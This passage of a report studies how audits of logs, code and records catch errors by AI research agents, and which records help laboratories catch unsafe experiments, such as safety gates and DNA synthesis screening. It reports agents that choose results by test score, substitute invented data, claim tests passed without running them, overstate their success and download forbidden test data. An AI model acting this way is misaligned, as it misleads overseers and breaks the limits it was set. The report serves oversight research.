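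The most serious scientific objection is that a poorly described failure can mislead whoever reuses it. Walters and colleagues heated each pair of powders to roughly two-thirds of the lower melting point in degrees Celsius, rounded down to the nearest hundred. For barium carbonate, which their table lists as melting at 811°C, and titanium dioxide, this gives 500°C. Labeling this pair "unreacted" would mean that nothing happened in an hour at 500°C, although chemists routinely make barium titanate from the same powders at much higher temperatures. A program given only the label might learn never to combine them. The result becomes useful when the temperature is recorded with it. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) uses the 1,035 pairs to predict the temperatures at which reactions begin, and a pair that has not reacted at 500°C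 helps set the lower limit.

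## How well do audits of the record catch errors?

Most measurements of audit accuracy use computational research done by AI agents, such as writing a program that classifies stars. This work needs no robots or samples, and nearly every step leaves a file. Researchers can therefore plant an error in a finished project and count how often auditors find it. Most of the auditors in these tests are language models too.

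### Auditing with and without the logs

*The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, September 2025) compares audits of the same projects with and without their records. The projects came from Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two AI systems that take machine-learning research from an idea to a written paper. Luo and colleagues invented a task for both systems so that the answers could not have been in the systems' training data. The task was to learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes.

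Some faults arose on their own. In one experiment, researchers swapped the final test scores of five versions of a project so that the version with the worst training results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that version in 49 per cent of trials, compared with none before the swap. It was using the test score to decide what to report, which inflates the result just as reporting the highest of 100 noisy yields would.

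The systems also sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller or invented dataset, and the papers did not always mention it. The team had deliberately mislabelled 20 or 30 per cent of the test examples, so a sound method could score only about 80 or 70 per cent. Three of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported a score of 100 per cent. Anyone who knew about the mislabelling could tell from the score alone that there was an error, much as a control well of known composition can reveal a faulty instrument.

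Neither system trained on the test data, so the team planted that fault by rewriting the code and changing the logs to match. For each of four faults, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault:

| Fault | Example | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | Testing a method only on easy datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
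| Data leakage | Training on data meant for the final test | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metric | Reporting only the more flattering of two measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | Running many versions and reporting the one with the best test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor's accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The records helped most with detecting data leakage, probably because leakage is directly visible in the code that splits the data.

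Even with the full record, the auditor flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects as well as 78 per cent of the faulty ones, so its flags needed checking. If one project in ten is faulty, an audit of 1,000 projects at these rates would flag 78 faulty ones and 270 sound ones, and only 22 per cent of the flags would be right. With the paper alone, between 10 and 11 per cent would be right, about the same as picking projects at random.

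Gemini 2.5 Flash is now an old and fairly small model, and newer auditors score much higher. The difference between the two conditions is the more lasting result, because even a better model cannot find a discarded run in a paper that doesn't mention it.

### How the trace is organised

In a November 2026 experiment, auditors found errors more reliably in one AI system's records than in those of two others, though all three had kept extensive records. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, compared their own research system with Kosmos, another AI scientist, and with a general-purpose programming agent. Each had built a program to classify stars that vary in brightness and written a report.

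The team took 50 claims from each report and had a language model falsify 25 of them, repeating this with five different selections. The changes altered a number or sample size, exaggerated an effect, removed a caveat or described a validation that had not taken place. An auditor with access to the system's trace then labelled every claim supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

Queen and colleagues scored the auditors with a measure called F1:

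F1 = 2*T* / (2*T* + *F* + *M*)

Here *T* is the number of falsified claims the auditor found, *M* is the number it missed, and *F* is the number of sound claims it flagged by mistake. An auditor that finds 24 of the 25 falsified claims and raises one false alarm scores 48/50, or 0.96. The best auditor, GPT-5.6-Sol, scored 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's trace. It scored lower on the other two traces, and weaker auditors trailed it by more on those than on DiscoveryAgent's.

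Without any trace, the same auditor scored 0.268 on DiscoveryAgent's claims, 0.135 on Kosmos's and 0.315 on the programming agent's, all below the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging every claim. These low scores can reflect proper caution, because the auditor had nothing to check the claims against and could answer "uncertain", which counted as a miss when the claim was falsified. For example, an auditor that finds four of the 25 falsified claims and raises one false alarm scores about 0.27.

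The three traces differed mainly in how easily an auditor could find the relevant evidence. DiscoveryAgent saves a checkpoint after every request to one of its tools and groups the checkpoints by the hypothesis under test. Each checkpoint has a readable summary, and the system labels every saved version of the code with the same round and request numbers as its checkpoint. Kosmos supplied 50 bundles of notebooks, transcripts and files. The programming agent left one large folder of code, data, figures and logs in time order.

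Some audits missed errors because of how the record was organised. One falsified claim from Kosmos gave the data coverage in one of the telescope's colour filters as 58.7 per cent instead of 44.3. Only three of six audits caught it, because the summary of the dataset pointed to another file instead of giving the true figure. The falsified version of the programming agent's report omitted a warning that the same data was used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed this because the evidence was scattered across several experiments. Two of nine audits missed an inflated accuracy score because the summaries mixed results from different versions of the model.

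The team that designed this test also built the winning system, and the claims differed between systems. To check whether DiscoveryAgent's claims were easier, the team asked language models to rate the difficulty of each falsification without knowing which system it came from. DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained among claims of similar difficulty. A more basic limit is that the correct label depends only on the trace. If DiscoveryAgent had made a mistake in its original analysis and faithfully reported the result, the correct label would still have been "supported".

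The same records helped the team deal with a real fault. In a project on protein mutations, DiscoveryAgent had downloaded part of the test data, despite instructions not to. An audit agent traced some of DiscoveryAgent's predictions to that download and identified the round in which it happened. The team restored the checkpoint from the end of round 5, tightened the agent's restrictions and resumed at round 6, keeping the earlier work.

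### Do agents' reports match their logs?

Tests with planted errors show what auditors can find, but not how often agents make such errors themselves. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in October, measured how often they do on unsolved research problems. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 computational follow-ups to their own papers. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 papers. Their instructions required the numbers in each paper to trace to its logs.

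An automated judge found that 114 of the 135 papers failed at least one integrity requirement. Reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85 papers (63 per cent), 90 papers did not match their code, and 68 reported work that the agent had not done. Only two presented numbers typed into the code as if the program had computed them.

The rate of unfaithful reporting varied widely between agents. Numbers contradicted the evidence in none of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers, three of GPT-5.6-Sol's and five of Claude Opus 5.5's, but in 77 of the 90 papers from the other six agents. The overall figure of 63 per cent therefore depends heavily on which agents took part.

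GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its own perfect score calls for some caution. It judged every paper four times, and Lee and colleagues counted a requirement as met only if at least three of the judgements agreed. In a check on 52 papers, the four overall decisions on integrity were the same for 86.5 per cent of the papers. The scientists also reviewed some of the papers, and the judge's assessments matched all 41 of their comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal. But the scientists didn't receive the logs, so this agreement doesn't test the count of 85.

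In one of the failures, an agent checked its own work for missing runs and did not find them. The agent, Claude Fable 5, had planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program that launched the runs included them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to check for missing runs, but this program took its list of expected runs from the first. It therefore reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. A check against the original plan would have caught the omission.

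In 128 of the 135 papers, the required files or records were inadequate. The missing items included dated plans written before the experiments and lists of attempted work. An auditor would need these plans and lists to check for selective reporting.

Unfaithful reports also occur in ordinary programming work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37 per cent). Of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, 69 per cent overstated the success of the work. In one case, an agent reported that it had repaired a database by creating the missing tables. It had changed the code, but the new routine discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment.

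The 37 per cent for programming reports and the 84 per cent for research papers are not directly comparable, because a longer text has more chances to be wrong. If errors are independent and equally likely in each claim, 84 per cent of texts with four times as many claims as the programming reports would contain at least one error.

### Leaving things out

A report can also be accurate but leave out most of what happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with their logs in 5,115 programming sessions. On average, a report referred to 9.4 per cent of the actions in the log.

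This alone is not evidence of deception, because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. A report that covered everything would be about as long as the log. Omission was also only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code.

An omission is misleading if the missing information would change a reader's conclusion. A report on the dye experiment can leave out 40 routine commands to the shaker without misleading anyone. A report that gives a best yield of 55 per cent but leaves out nine repeats of the same recipe that averaged 40 per cent is misleading, even if every sentence in it is true. Both reports might cover a tenth of the log, so the percentage covered can't be used to distinguish them. Deception in the usual sense also involves intent, which a log of actions doesn't show.

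Some of the reports contained claims that their logs could not support. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log contained only searches through the test files and no command to run them. An auditor can often catch this kind of error by asking which action could have produced the evidence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that when an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the actions it had taken, so a good place for an auditor to start is where the plan and the log differ.

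Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to automate the audit by using a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to assess whether the log supported individual claims. They then checked 99 of its answers by hand. The model had accepted 66 of the claims, and the human check accepted 36. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that failed the human check. Agreement between the two was low (Cohen's kappa was 0.185), so they drew no conclusions from the model's count of unsupported claims.

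Yang and colleagues had much better results with reports from the same public collection of sessions. They gave GPT-6 Astra the full report, the log and a guide to common kinds of false claim, then compared its verdicts with human labels for 419 reports. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports, was 93 per cent. The same model scored about 13 points lower when asked simply to find any unfaithful claims. Because the two studies used different models and tasks, they don't show which change made the difference. But given how much their results varied, a laboratory should compare an automated auditor with human judgements before relying on it.

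### When every file agrees

An auditor that compares a report with its log can miss an error that appears in both. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested this in a November study of CrossAudit, which combines fixed rules with a language model from a different company than the model that did the work.

Dong started with 74 correct scientific programs and built a small package around each, containing the program, a log of its run, a file of results and a report that gave the source of every number. Dong then made a faulty copy of every package. In 49 copies, the files contradicted one another. In the other 25, the same false value appeared in the log, the results and the report, off by either 5 per cent or a factor of 1,000.

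The rules flagged all 49 inconsistent packages but none of the 25 consistent fabrications, because every number in those matched its source. The language model flagged 23 of the 25, usually after working out the answer from the program. In one package, the files all gave a value of 1,000, but the model calculated that it should be 1. The model had a sound reason for 21 of the 23 flags, and the other two rested on wrong calculations.

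The language model also flagged 12 of the 74 original packages. Dong read these objections and found that eight were correct. Those eight packages contained mistakes that Dong had made while building them, such as a unit label that contradicted the program's documentation. The model therefore wrongly flagged only four of the 74 packages, or 5 per cent. People who test an auditor on supposedly clean records may overcount false alarms if they don't read its objections.

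Running the programs again is a more direct check, but even this missed four faults. The comparison ignored very small absolute differences, by default anything below about 0.00000001. If a program's correct output is 2 trillionths and the report gives 2 billionths, the report is wrong by a factor of 1,000 but still passes. The acceptable difference needs to depend on the quantity the program calculates.

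A second test used extracts from four tables of physical data, on concrete, aerofoil noise, a power plant and superconductors. Half of the 280 extracts had one planted fault, such as mixed units or swapped columns. Dong compared the language model with a validator, a program that applied rules written from the description of each column:

| Auditor | Faulty extracts flagged, out of 140 | Sound extracts flagged, out of 140 |
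|---|---|---|
| Validator | 92 | 0 |
| Language model | 65 | 4 |
| Both together | 112 | 4 |

The language model was useful for faults that took some scientific reasoning to detect. One row gave three atoms a mean radius of 1.6 picometres, although their radii differed by 135 picometres. The model flagged this as impossible, and the value was actually in ångströms. But the model did worse than the validator on every fault that the validator's rules covered. It flagged none of the 20 extracts with duplicated rows.

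It also missed all 20 extracts in which Dong had shuffled the measured results among the rows. This is worrying for a laboratory because attaching yields to the wrong wells would create the same kind of error. Each yield would still be plausible but would be matched to the wrong recipe. Tracking the plates or repeating a few wells would be a better way to find this error than reading the table.

In Dong's third test, on scientific code, an auditor's performance depended heavily on its instructions. Each program was meant to solve one step of a larger problem. When the instructions described the whole problem, the auditor flagged 88 per cent of the defective programs and 69 per cent of the correct ones, sometimes on the grounds that a single step did not solve the whole problem. When the instructions named the single step as the task, the figures for the same programs fell to 73 and 36 per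 cent.

These figures combine eight readings of each program. In a similar test on general-purpose code, the auditor caught 11 per cent of the defective programs with one reading and 30 per cent with eight, but the eight readings also led it to flag 16 per cent of the correct programs. Extra readings cost more and produce more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the number of readings and the false-alarm rate.

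The choice of auditor matters too. The model that had written the programs for the other tests also audited the data tables, and it wrongly flagged 67 of the 140 sound extracts. In at least 48 cases it misstated what was in the file, such as the number of rows. These errors could reflect the model's general ability, so they aren't evidence that models are bad at judging their own work.

### What research systems make public

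Outside auditors can use logs and code only if somebody releases them. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey from August 2026, reports what was publicly available for 24 working research systems:

| Public information | Systems, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) |
| Any method for checking novelty | 9 (38%) |

A random seed is the starting number that lets someone rerun a computation with the same random choices, but it doesn't show what the system did the first time. So at most nine of the systems had published the kind of traces that helped the auditors in the experiments above. The rest may keep traces privately.

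The count of novelty checks is less certain than the other counts because the survey's two coders agreed less often on that question. Most of the systems do computational research, but a few work in chemistry or materials science. Nine systems had some form of closed loop, but only one, CAMEO, had an independently validated check inside the loop. CAMEO is a materials system that predates agents based on language models and tests its predictions with physical measurements.

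### People, programs and both

Queen and colleagues also tested how well people find errors by giving eight machine-learning researchers up to an hour to review an AI-written paper with 36 planted errors. The team had removed the easiest errors beforehand. Four reviewers received the paper and the code, and could search the code but not use AI. The other four also received the agent's checkpoints and could question an audit agent about them.

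Reviewers in the first group found an average of 0.25 planted errors each, and those in the second found 3.5. The first group spent up to four hours in total and found one error, while the second spent at most 17 minutes of reviewer time per error. The groups were very small. The second group also had both better records and an AI assistant, so the experiment doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

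| Auditor | What it caught | What it missed | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | All 49 packages with inconsistent files | All 25 consistent fabrications | Not reported |
| Language model with records | 23 of the 25 fabrications; nearly all falsified claims in DiscoveryAgent's lists | Duplicated rows and shuffled results in data tables | About 28 minutes a paper in *Into the Unknown* |
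| People with the paper and code | 0.25 of 36 planted errors each | Nearly all of them | Up to an hour each |
| People with the paper, code, checkpoints and an audit agent | 3.5 of 36 planted errors each | About nine-tenths of them | Up to an hour each |
| Fixed rules and a language model | 112 of 140 faulty data extracts | The other 28 | Not reported |

The audit took an average of 28 minutes per paper across all 135 papers in *Into the Unknown*. The agents took an average of 14.4 hours to write each paper, so the audit added only about 3 per cent to the running time. None of these studies fully compares financial costs, including computing and staff time.

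Reviewers with an audit agent found less than a tenth of the planted errors in a whole paper, whereas the automated auditors found nearly all the falsified claims in DiscoveryAgent's lists. The form of the task probably explains part of this difference. The automated auditors had to judge each of 50 separate claims, but the reviewers first had to decide which sentences to check. The errors also differed, and the reviewers had limited time. Still, the comparison suggests that dividing a report into claims, each with a claim-evidence link, would make audits more thorough.

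A human reviewer also used a figure in the paper to dispute an error that the audit agent had reported, and the agent withdrew the finding. Recognising some errors requires knowledge of the subject. In a genetics project, a later audit found that DiscoveryAgent had treated genes as members of the same family because their names began with the same letters. The log recorded this rule accurately, but a reader would need to know that genes whose names start with "CD" can be unrelated to recognise it as a mistake.

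Rules make a good first step because they are repeatable and flagged none of Dong's sound packages or extracts. A language model can then read the full trace for errors that no rule describes. People are most useful for judging the model's objections and checking assumptions that depend on the field. Correcting an error also takes time. In Yang and colleagues' programming sessions, dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. Rerunning a laboratory experiment would usually take far longer.

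### How far the results apply to physical laboratories

Much of an autonomous laboratory's work is computation, and the findings probably apply best to that part. An agent that analyses dye yields can select the best run after seeing the results, misreport a number or claim a check it never performed. An auditor needs the code and the full list of runs to catch these errors, just as in machine-learning research. The detection rates will probably differ, because even within computational work they varied with the auditor, the instructions and the type of fault.

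The findings apply less well to what the robots physically do. If a blocked tip goes unrecorded, the files will all agree with one another, as they did in Dong's consistent fabrications. The language model caught most of those fabrications because it could calculate the right answer from the program. It cannot calculate the yield of an untested recipe this way, so it could flag only an impossible or very surprising value. Finding the fault would take a second sensor, a retained sample or a repeat of the experiment.

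Errors are also harder to correct in the physical world. DiscoveryAgent's team could return to round 5 because the saved files were enough to recreate the project's state. A chemist can restore an optimiser's data in the same way, but not the reagents it has used up or a sample that has since degraded.

The audits of physical experiments described earlier do not show what share of errors an audit catches. The synchrotron audit counted only errors that somebody had already caught. Critics of the A-Lab and MatterGen found serious problems in the published data, but nobody knows how many errors the critics' methods would have missed.

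A laboratory could measure how well its audits catch errors by planting faults. It might load some wells with a solution at half the usual strength, keep the list of those wells from the auditors, and exclude the results from the optimiser's data. It would need to plant a fairly large number of faults to estimate the detection rate precisely. If auditors found 15 of 20, the observed rate would be 75 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 51 to 91 per cent.

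## Which records help people catch unsafe experiments and results?

A record can prevent harm only if a person or program reads it early enough, and how early depends on the danger. For example, an audit of a finished experiment may come in time to correct a wrong yield, but it comes too late to prevent a fire.

| Danger | Records most likely to reveal it | When they can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
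| Accident during a run | Commands, sensor readings, camera images | Before the run if a command breaks a known limit, during it if a reading approaches one |
| Request for a harmful experiment | Customer's identity, the order or protocol, earlier refusals | Before the run |
| Hazardous result from a harmless project | Measurements and their analysis, orders for follow-up material | After the result exists, but possibly before the next run |

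### Checking commands before a run

Robots add some hazards to those of an ordinary laboratory. *PREVENT* (2025), which describes a safety system for mobile robot chemists, points out that the robots' lithium-ion batteries can explode in a fire. The laser and force sensors on such robots do not detect a vial or a contaminated glove in the way, and a robot may drop a vial without anyone noticing.

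Zhang and colleagues propose a safety gate with the OpenSDL event ledger. Before a command reaches a device, the gate checks the command's units, whether its value is within the permitted range, and whether the device is free. In their sample description, a heater accepts targets from 4 to 150°C, so the gate would refuse a command for 200°C.

A command for 100°C would pass that range check even if the mixture in the heater has to stay below 80°C. So the gate also needs the limit for that experiment, which somebody has to enter. QUANTA, the system for electrical measurements, already has such limits.

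Even a correct command can lead to an accident. If the reaction releases heat, a mixture in a heater set to 70°C could rise above 80°C.

### Margins during a run

The proposed gate therefore also monitors the run. If the temperature must stay below 80°C, the margin at any moment is 80°C minus the reading. Readings of 25, 61, 76 and 70°C give margins of 55, 19, 4 and 10°C. The margin for the whole run is the smallest of these, 4°C. A run that peaked at 83°C would have a margin of −3°C, and a negative margin means the run broke the rule.

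To compare different kinds of rule, Zhang and colleagues divide each margin by a fixed scale and take the smallest result. With invented numbers, the same run might look like this:

| Rule | Worst reading | Margin | Scale | Scaled margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature at most 80°C | 76°C | 4°C | 10°C | 0.4 |
| Robot's contact force at most 20 newtons | 14 newtons | 6 newtons | 10 newtons | 0.6 |
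| Robot at least 30 mm from glassware | 32 mm | 2 mm | 10 mm | 0.2 |

The overall margin is 0.2, which comes from the robot's distance to the glassware. With a threshold of 0.25, the gate would have stopped the run at that point, although the robot had not broken any rule. The scales are a matter of judgement. With a temperature scale of 40°C, the 4°C margin would become 0.1, and temperature would look like the most urgent problem. An investigator therefore needs the scales as well as the margins, and the laboratory should set the scales before the run.

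A margin of 4°C also depends on the thermometer's accuracy. If the thermometer reads 5°C low, the mixture actually reached 81°C. Even an accurate thermometer could miss a peak between readings. If the mixture can heat or cool by 2°C a second and the sensor reports every five seconds, the temperature could climb from 76 to 81°C and return to 76°C by the next reading.

The gate would also stop a run if a safety reading was invalid or out of date, or if a device stopped sending the regular signal that shows it is still connected. It would keep monitoring while a reaction heats or cools, independently of the AI model that proposes actions, and might respond to a problem by setting the heater to a safe temperature. Some operations, such as mixing two liquids, can't be reversed, so the design has laboratories label them in advance. The software can then ask for a higher level of approval or refuse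 to retry them automatically.

Margins are worth recording even when no run violates a limit. Suppose an optimiser's last four runs had margins of 15, 11, 7 and 4°C. A log with only "no violation" for each run would not show that the optimiser was moving towards the limit.

### What nobody has tested on hardware

Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the gate on real equipment. They plan to introduce faults on purpose, such as displaced labware, a slipping grip, a lost message or overheating, and to measure four things:

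- how often an operation breaks a safety rule
- what share of hazardous actions the gate stops
- how often it stops a normal action
- how long the laboratory takes to reach a safe state after a fault

They also still have to test fault recovery and whether the system works when one device replaces another. Any comparison with the gate switched off would take place in a simulation, or with real controllers connected to a simulated environment after a risk assessment. With real controllers, physical interlocks, which stop a machine whatever the software does, would stay on.

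A clean safety record can't replace these tests. If a laboratory completes 200 independent runs without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. And if nothing dangerous came up in those runs, they provide very little evidence about whether the gate works.

The gate also covers only hazards that have a written rule. Zhang and colleagues leave other chemical, pressure and biological hazards to separate controls and human approval.

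Cameras can catch some of what the rules miss. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an AI model looks for fires, missing protective equipment and people who may have collapsed, and communicates with the robots. In tests with data from a laboratory with three mobile robots, it scored 97 per cent for spotting possible hazards and 95 per cent for its decisions. These are good results, but a monitor that checked a room every minute and was wrong 3 per cent of the time would make about 43 mistakes a day. Staff might start to ignore it if most of those were false alarms.

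### Accidents and near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but happened not to. Three faults in real autonomous laboratories nearly fit this definition: the misaligned robot at Argonne, the misplaced vial in the *ARChemist* experiments and the failed instrument in Singapore.

All three are known because researchers mentioned them in papers as failed runs or lessons from development. None involved a documented injury. A misplaced vial is a nuisance when its contents are harmless, but if it held a toxic or flammable liquid, the same movement would be a near miss that other users of the robot should hear about quickly.

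Papers are a poor way to tell people about accidents. They appear long after the event, and authors have little reason to include a fault that did not affect the results. Papers therefore can't be used to estimate how often accidents happen in autonomous laboratories.

A useful entry for a near miss would include the command, the readings before and after, the gate's decision, and anything a person did to override it or clean up. If the entry leaves out what the person did, an investigator might credit the gate with a recovery that a student made by hand.

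### Who ordered the DNA?

When a person wants a harmful experiment to succeed, the evidence is in what they request. Sensors are little help because every machine may work normally. Companies that make DNA to order have the most developed system for checking requests, since they can examine an order before shipping it.

Suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids check both the sequence and the customer. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent standards agree on verifying every customer's identity. If an order contains a sequence of concern, a stretch of genetic material linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, the supplier should also check that the customer and the intended use are legitimate. A complete file would therefore hold the customer's identity, the sequence, the screening result, the correspondence and the decision.

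The records should also include refusals. If a supplier turns down an order and the same customer returns a month later with a different explanation, the earlier correspondence may be the only sign that something is wrong.

An autonomous laboratory makes it harder to say who the customer is. Suppose an AI agent orders 12 pieces of DNA at 3 a.m. and the screening flags one. The supplier needs to reach a person who can explain the order, and that person may be seeing it for the first time. A decision record that links the order to a hypothesis and to whoever approved the purchase would let that person answer, and would be stronger evidence than the agent's own explanation.

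Some laboratories make their own DNA with a benchtop synthesizer, which an agent could operate directly. When they do, no supplier sees the sequence, so the check has to happen in or through the synthesizer.

NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that watermarks AI-generated protein designs without degrading their function. A supplier could use the watermark as evidence of where a design came from. The absence of a watermark would show very little, since an unmarked design might come from a person or from a tool that doesn't add one.

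### Requests to remote laboratories

A remotely operated laboratory runs experiments that customers send over the internet. Its machines need exact instructions, so it receives far more evidence than a DNA supplier, which may see only a sequence and a stated purpose. The laboratory can record the customer's identity, the full protocol, the materials, which controller issued each command, and any step it refused and why.

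This evidence still has gaps. A single step may look harmless, and each laboratory may receive too little of a project to judge it. The rules on DNA screening cover only the supply of genetic material and synthesis machines, so they do not cover how a remote laboratory should assess a chemistry protocol, for example. People at the yeast laboratory that runs Eve reviewed each plan for safety, and people at a remote laboratory could do the same for requests that its software flags as unusual.

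### Screening rules in December 2026

The White House issued a new national policy on screening DNA and RNA synthesis on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA. The screening service must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier must report concerns it can't resolve. A benchtop synthesizer must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

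Suppliers must keep records of screening and customer interactions for at least eight years, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. But the policy takes effect in phases and won't be fully in force until October 2027. Its purchasing deadlines had not yet passed at the end of November.

The policy does not cover privately funded work. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25 per cent of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. The main screening document for this work is guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services. The guidance recommends that everyone involved keep records of transfers of sequences of concern, according to ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*. Binding laws on listed pathogens and on exports still apply. According to *Biosecurity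 in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, the department first issued guidance in 2010 partly to help suppliers comply with these laws. Bills in both chambers of Congress could extend the screening requirements to all suppliers.

Britain's voluntary guidance from October 2024 asks nucleic acid suppliers to verify the customer's identity for every order and keep the information, but doesn't specify for how long. Suppliers should ask customers to update it every 18 months (*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). In August 2026, ministers were considering legislation, and one option was to add screening to existing laws, according to people familiar with the plans cited in The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

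The European Commission proposed binding requirements in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. Peresson and Stadler (2026) argue in *Closing the implementation gap* that these would fill gaps left by voluntary screening, especially among small suppliers and makers of benchtop machines. In June 2026, the EU's member governments had only begun to discuss the proposed regulation, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. It is therefore very unlikely to be in force yet.

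| Where | Position in December 2026 | Records |
|---|---|---|
| US, federally funded | Mandatory policy issued, full force in October 2027 | Screening results and customer interactions, for at least eight years |
| US, privately funded | Voluntary guidance, alongside binding law on listed pathogens and exports | Transfers of sequences of concern |
| UK | Voluntary guidance | Customer information, with an update every 18 months |
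| EU | Proposal for mandatory screening | Traceability of products of concern, if the proposal becomes law |

National rules may affect suppliers abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to sell to American customers. But this incentive gives a supplier with only private, local customers little reason to change.

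The case for mandatory screening is strong, because under a voluntary system a customer with bad intentions can look for a supplier that doesn't check. Experts estimate that 20 per cent of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). The report also cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, though that ratio is uncertain because it depends on how likely people think a rare and very costly attack is.

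### When a harmless project produces a hazard

A laboratory can produce a hazardous result even when its customer is honest, its protocol is safe and its machines work. Suppose a laboratory is looking for a pesticide, and its optimiser scores each candidate only by its effect on the insects. Some of the best candidates may also be dangerous to people, but the score does not measure that danger, so the optimiser will choose similar compounds for the next runs. If the first dangerous compound appears at midnight, in run 40 of a 100-run campaign, the laboratory could have dozens of related compounds by morning.

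The laboratory therefore needs to decide in advance what should stop the loop. It could stop for a measured or predicted toxicity above a set level, an unexpected release of gas or heat, or a match to a sequence of concern. The software would hold the next proposal until a person reviews the result.

Reviewers can handle false alarms if each review is short. If the toxicity prediction wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless compounds, a campaign with 1,000 harmless compounds produces 50 unnecessary reviews, which take 12.5 hours at 15 minutes each. Missed hazards are a bigger worry. The chemistry agent that mishandled a molecular string wrongly reported a side effect, but the same kind of mistake could make it answer "No" when a side effect is real. So reviewers should sometimes check the tool calls behind reassuring answers as well as warnings.

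The first people to tell are those who may touch the sample, such as the technician who will open the incubator in the morning. The scientist in charge and the institution's safety staff come next, because they can decide whether to continue the experiment and whether to store or destroy the material.

The material mainly determines whether the laboratory must also tell a public authority. American law requires laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins to report a theft, loss or release. If the next experiment needs synthetic DNA, ordering it may also trigger a report, because the screening service would flag a sequence of concern whatever the project's original purpose. A newly made toxic chemical might fall outside both arrangements, in which case the laboratory needs its own rule for who decides whether to report it and how quickly they must decide.

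### Who should be able to read the logs?

A complete record of a hazardous result may contain everything a reader needs to reproduce it, but there is evidence that auditors find far more errors when they have the full logs and code. The best compromise is to give a few named reviewers the full record and everyone else a version without the dangerous details.

Zhang and colleagues propose three levels of release. The most open contains data formats, simulators and cleaned records of runs. The next adds configurations and logs from tests that connect real controllers to a simulated environment. The most detailed adds calibration files, raw records and the software for the physical devices, where the laboratory has permission to share them. For a restricted protocol, the laboratory would publish a simulated substitute. It could also publish a hash of the original log so that reviewers who later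 received a copy could confirm it was unaltered.

The restrictions have to cover AI agents as well as people. An agent that can search every old log could reveal a dangerous recipe to a user who isn't allowed to see it.

Screening records also need protection because they could help someone avoid detection. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets goals for 2030 that more than 80 per cent of suppliers will screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent will recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If exactly 80 per cent screened and nine in ten of those recognised a particular sequence, a person ordering it from a randomly chosen supplier would have a 72 per cent chance of being detected. Someone who knew which suppliers didn't screen would have almost no chance of being detected. Monrad and colleagues therefore want public disclosures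 to leave some uncertainty about which suppliers might let an order through.

Secrecy can also protect a careless laboratory or supplier from criticism. Giving outside inspectors full access reduces that risk, as does logging who has opened or withheld each file. Under the new American policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology will test screening services and suppliers with deliberately difficult orders. It can do this without publishing which sequences a supplier missed.

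### Sharing reports of incidents

The main argument for sharing incident reports is that each laboratory sees too few incidents to learn much from its own. Suppose a fault in a popular robot causes a near miss once in 10,000 runs. A laboratory that does 2,000 runs a year will see it about once in five years and may dismiss it as bad luck. Fifty such laboratories together will see it about ten times a year, enough to recognise a pattern and warn the manufacturer.

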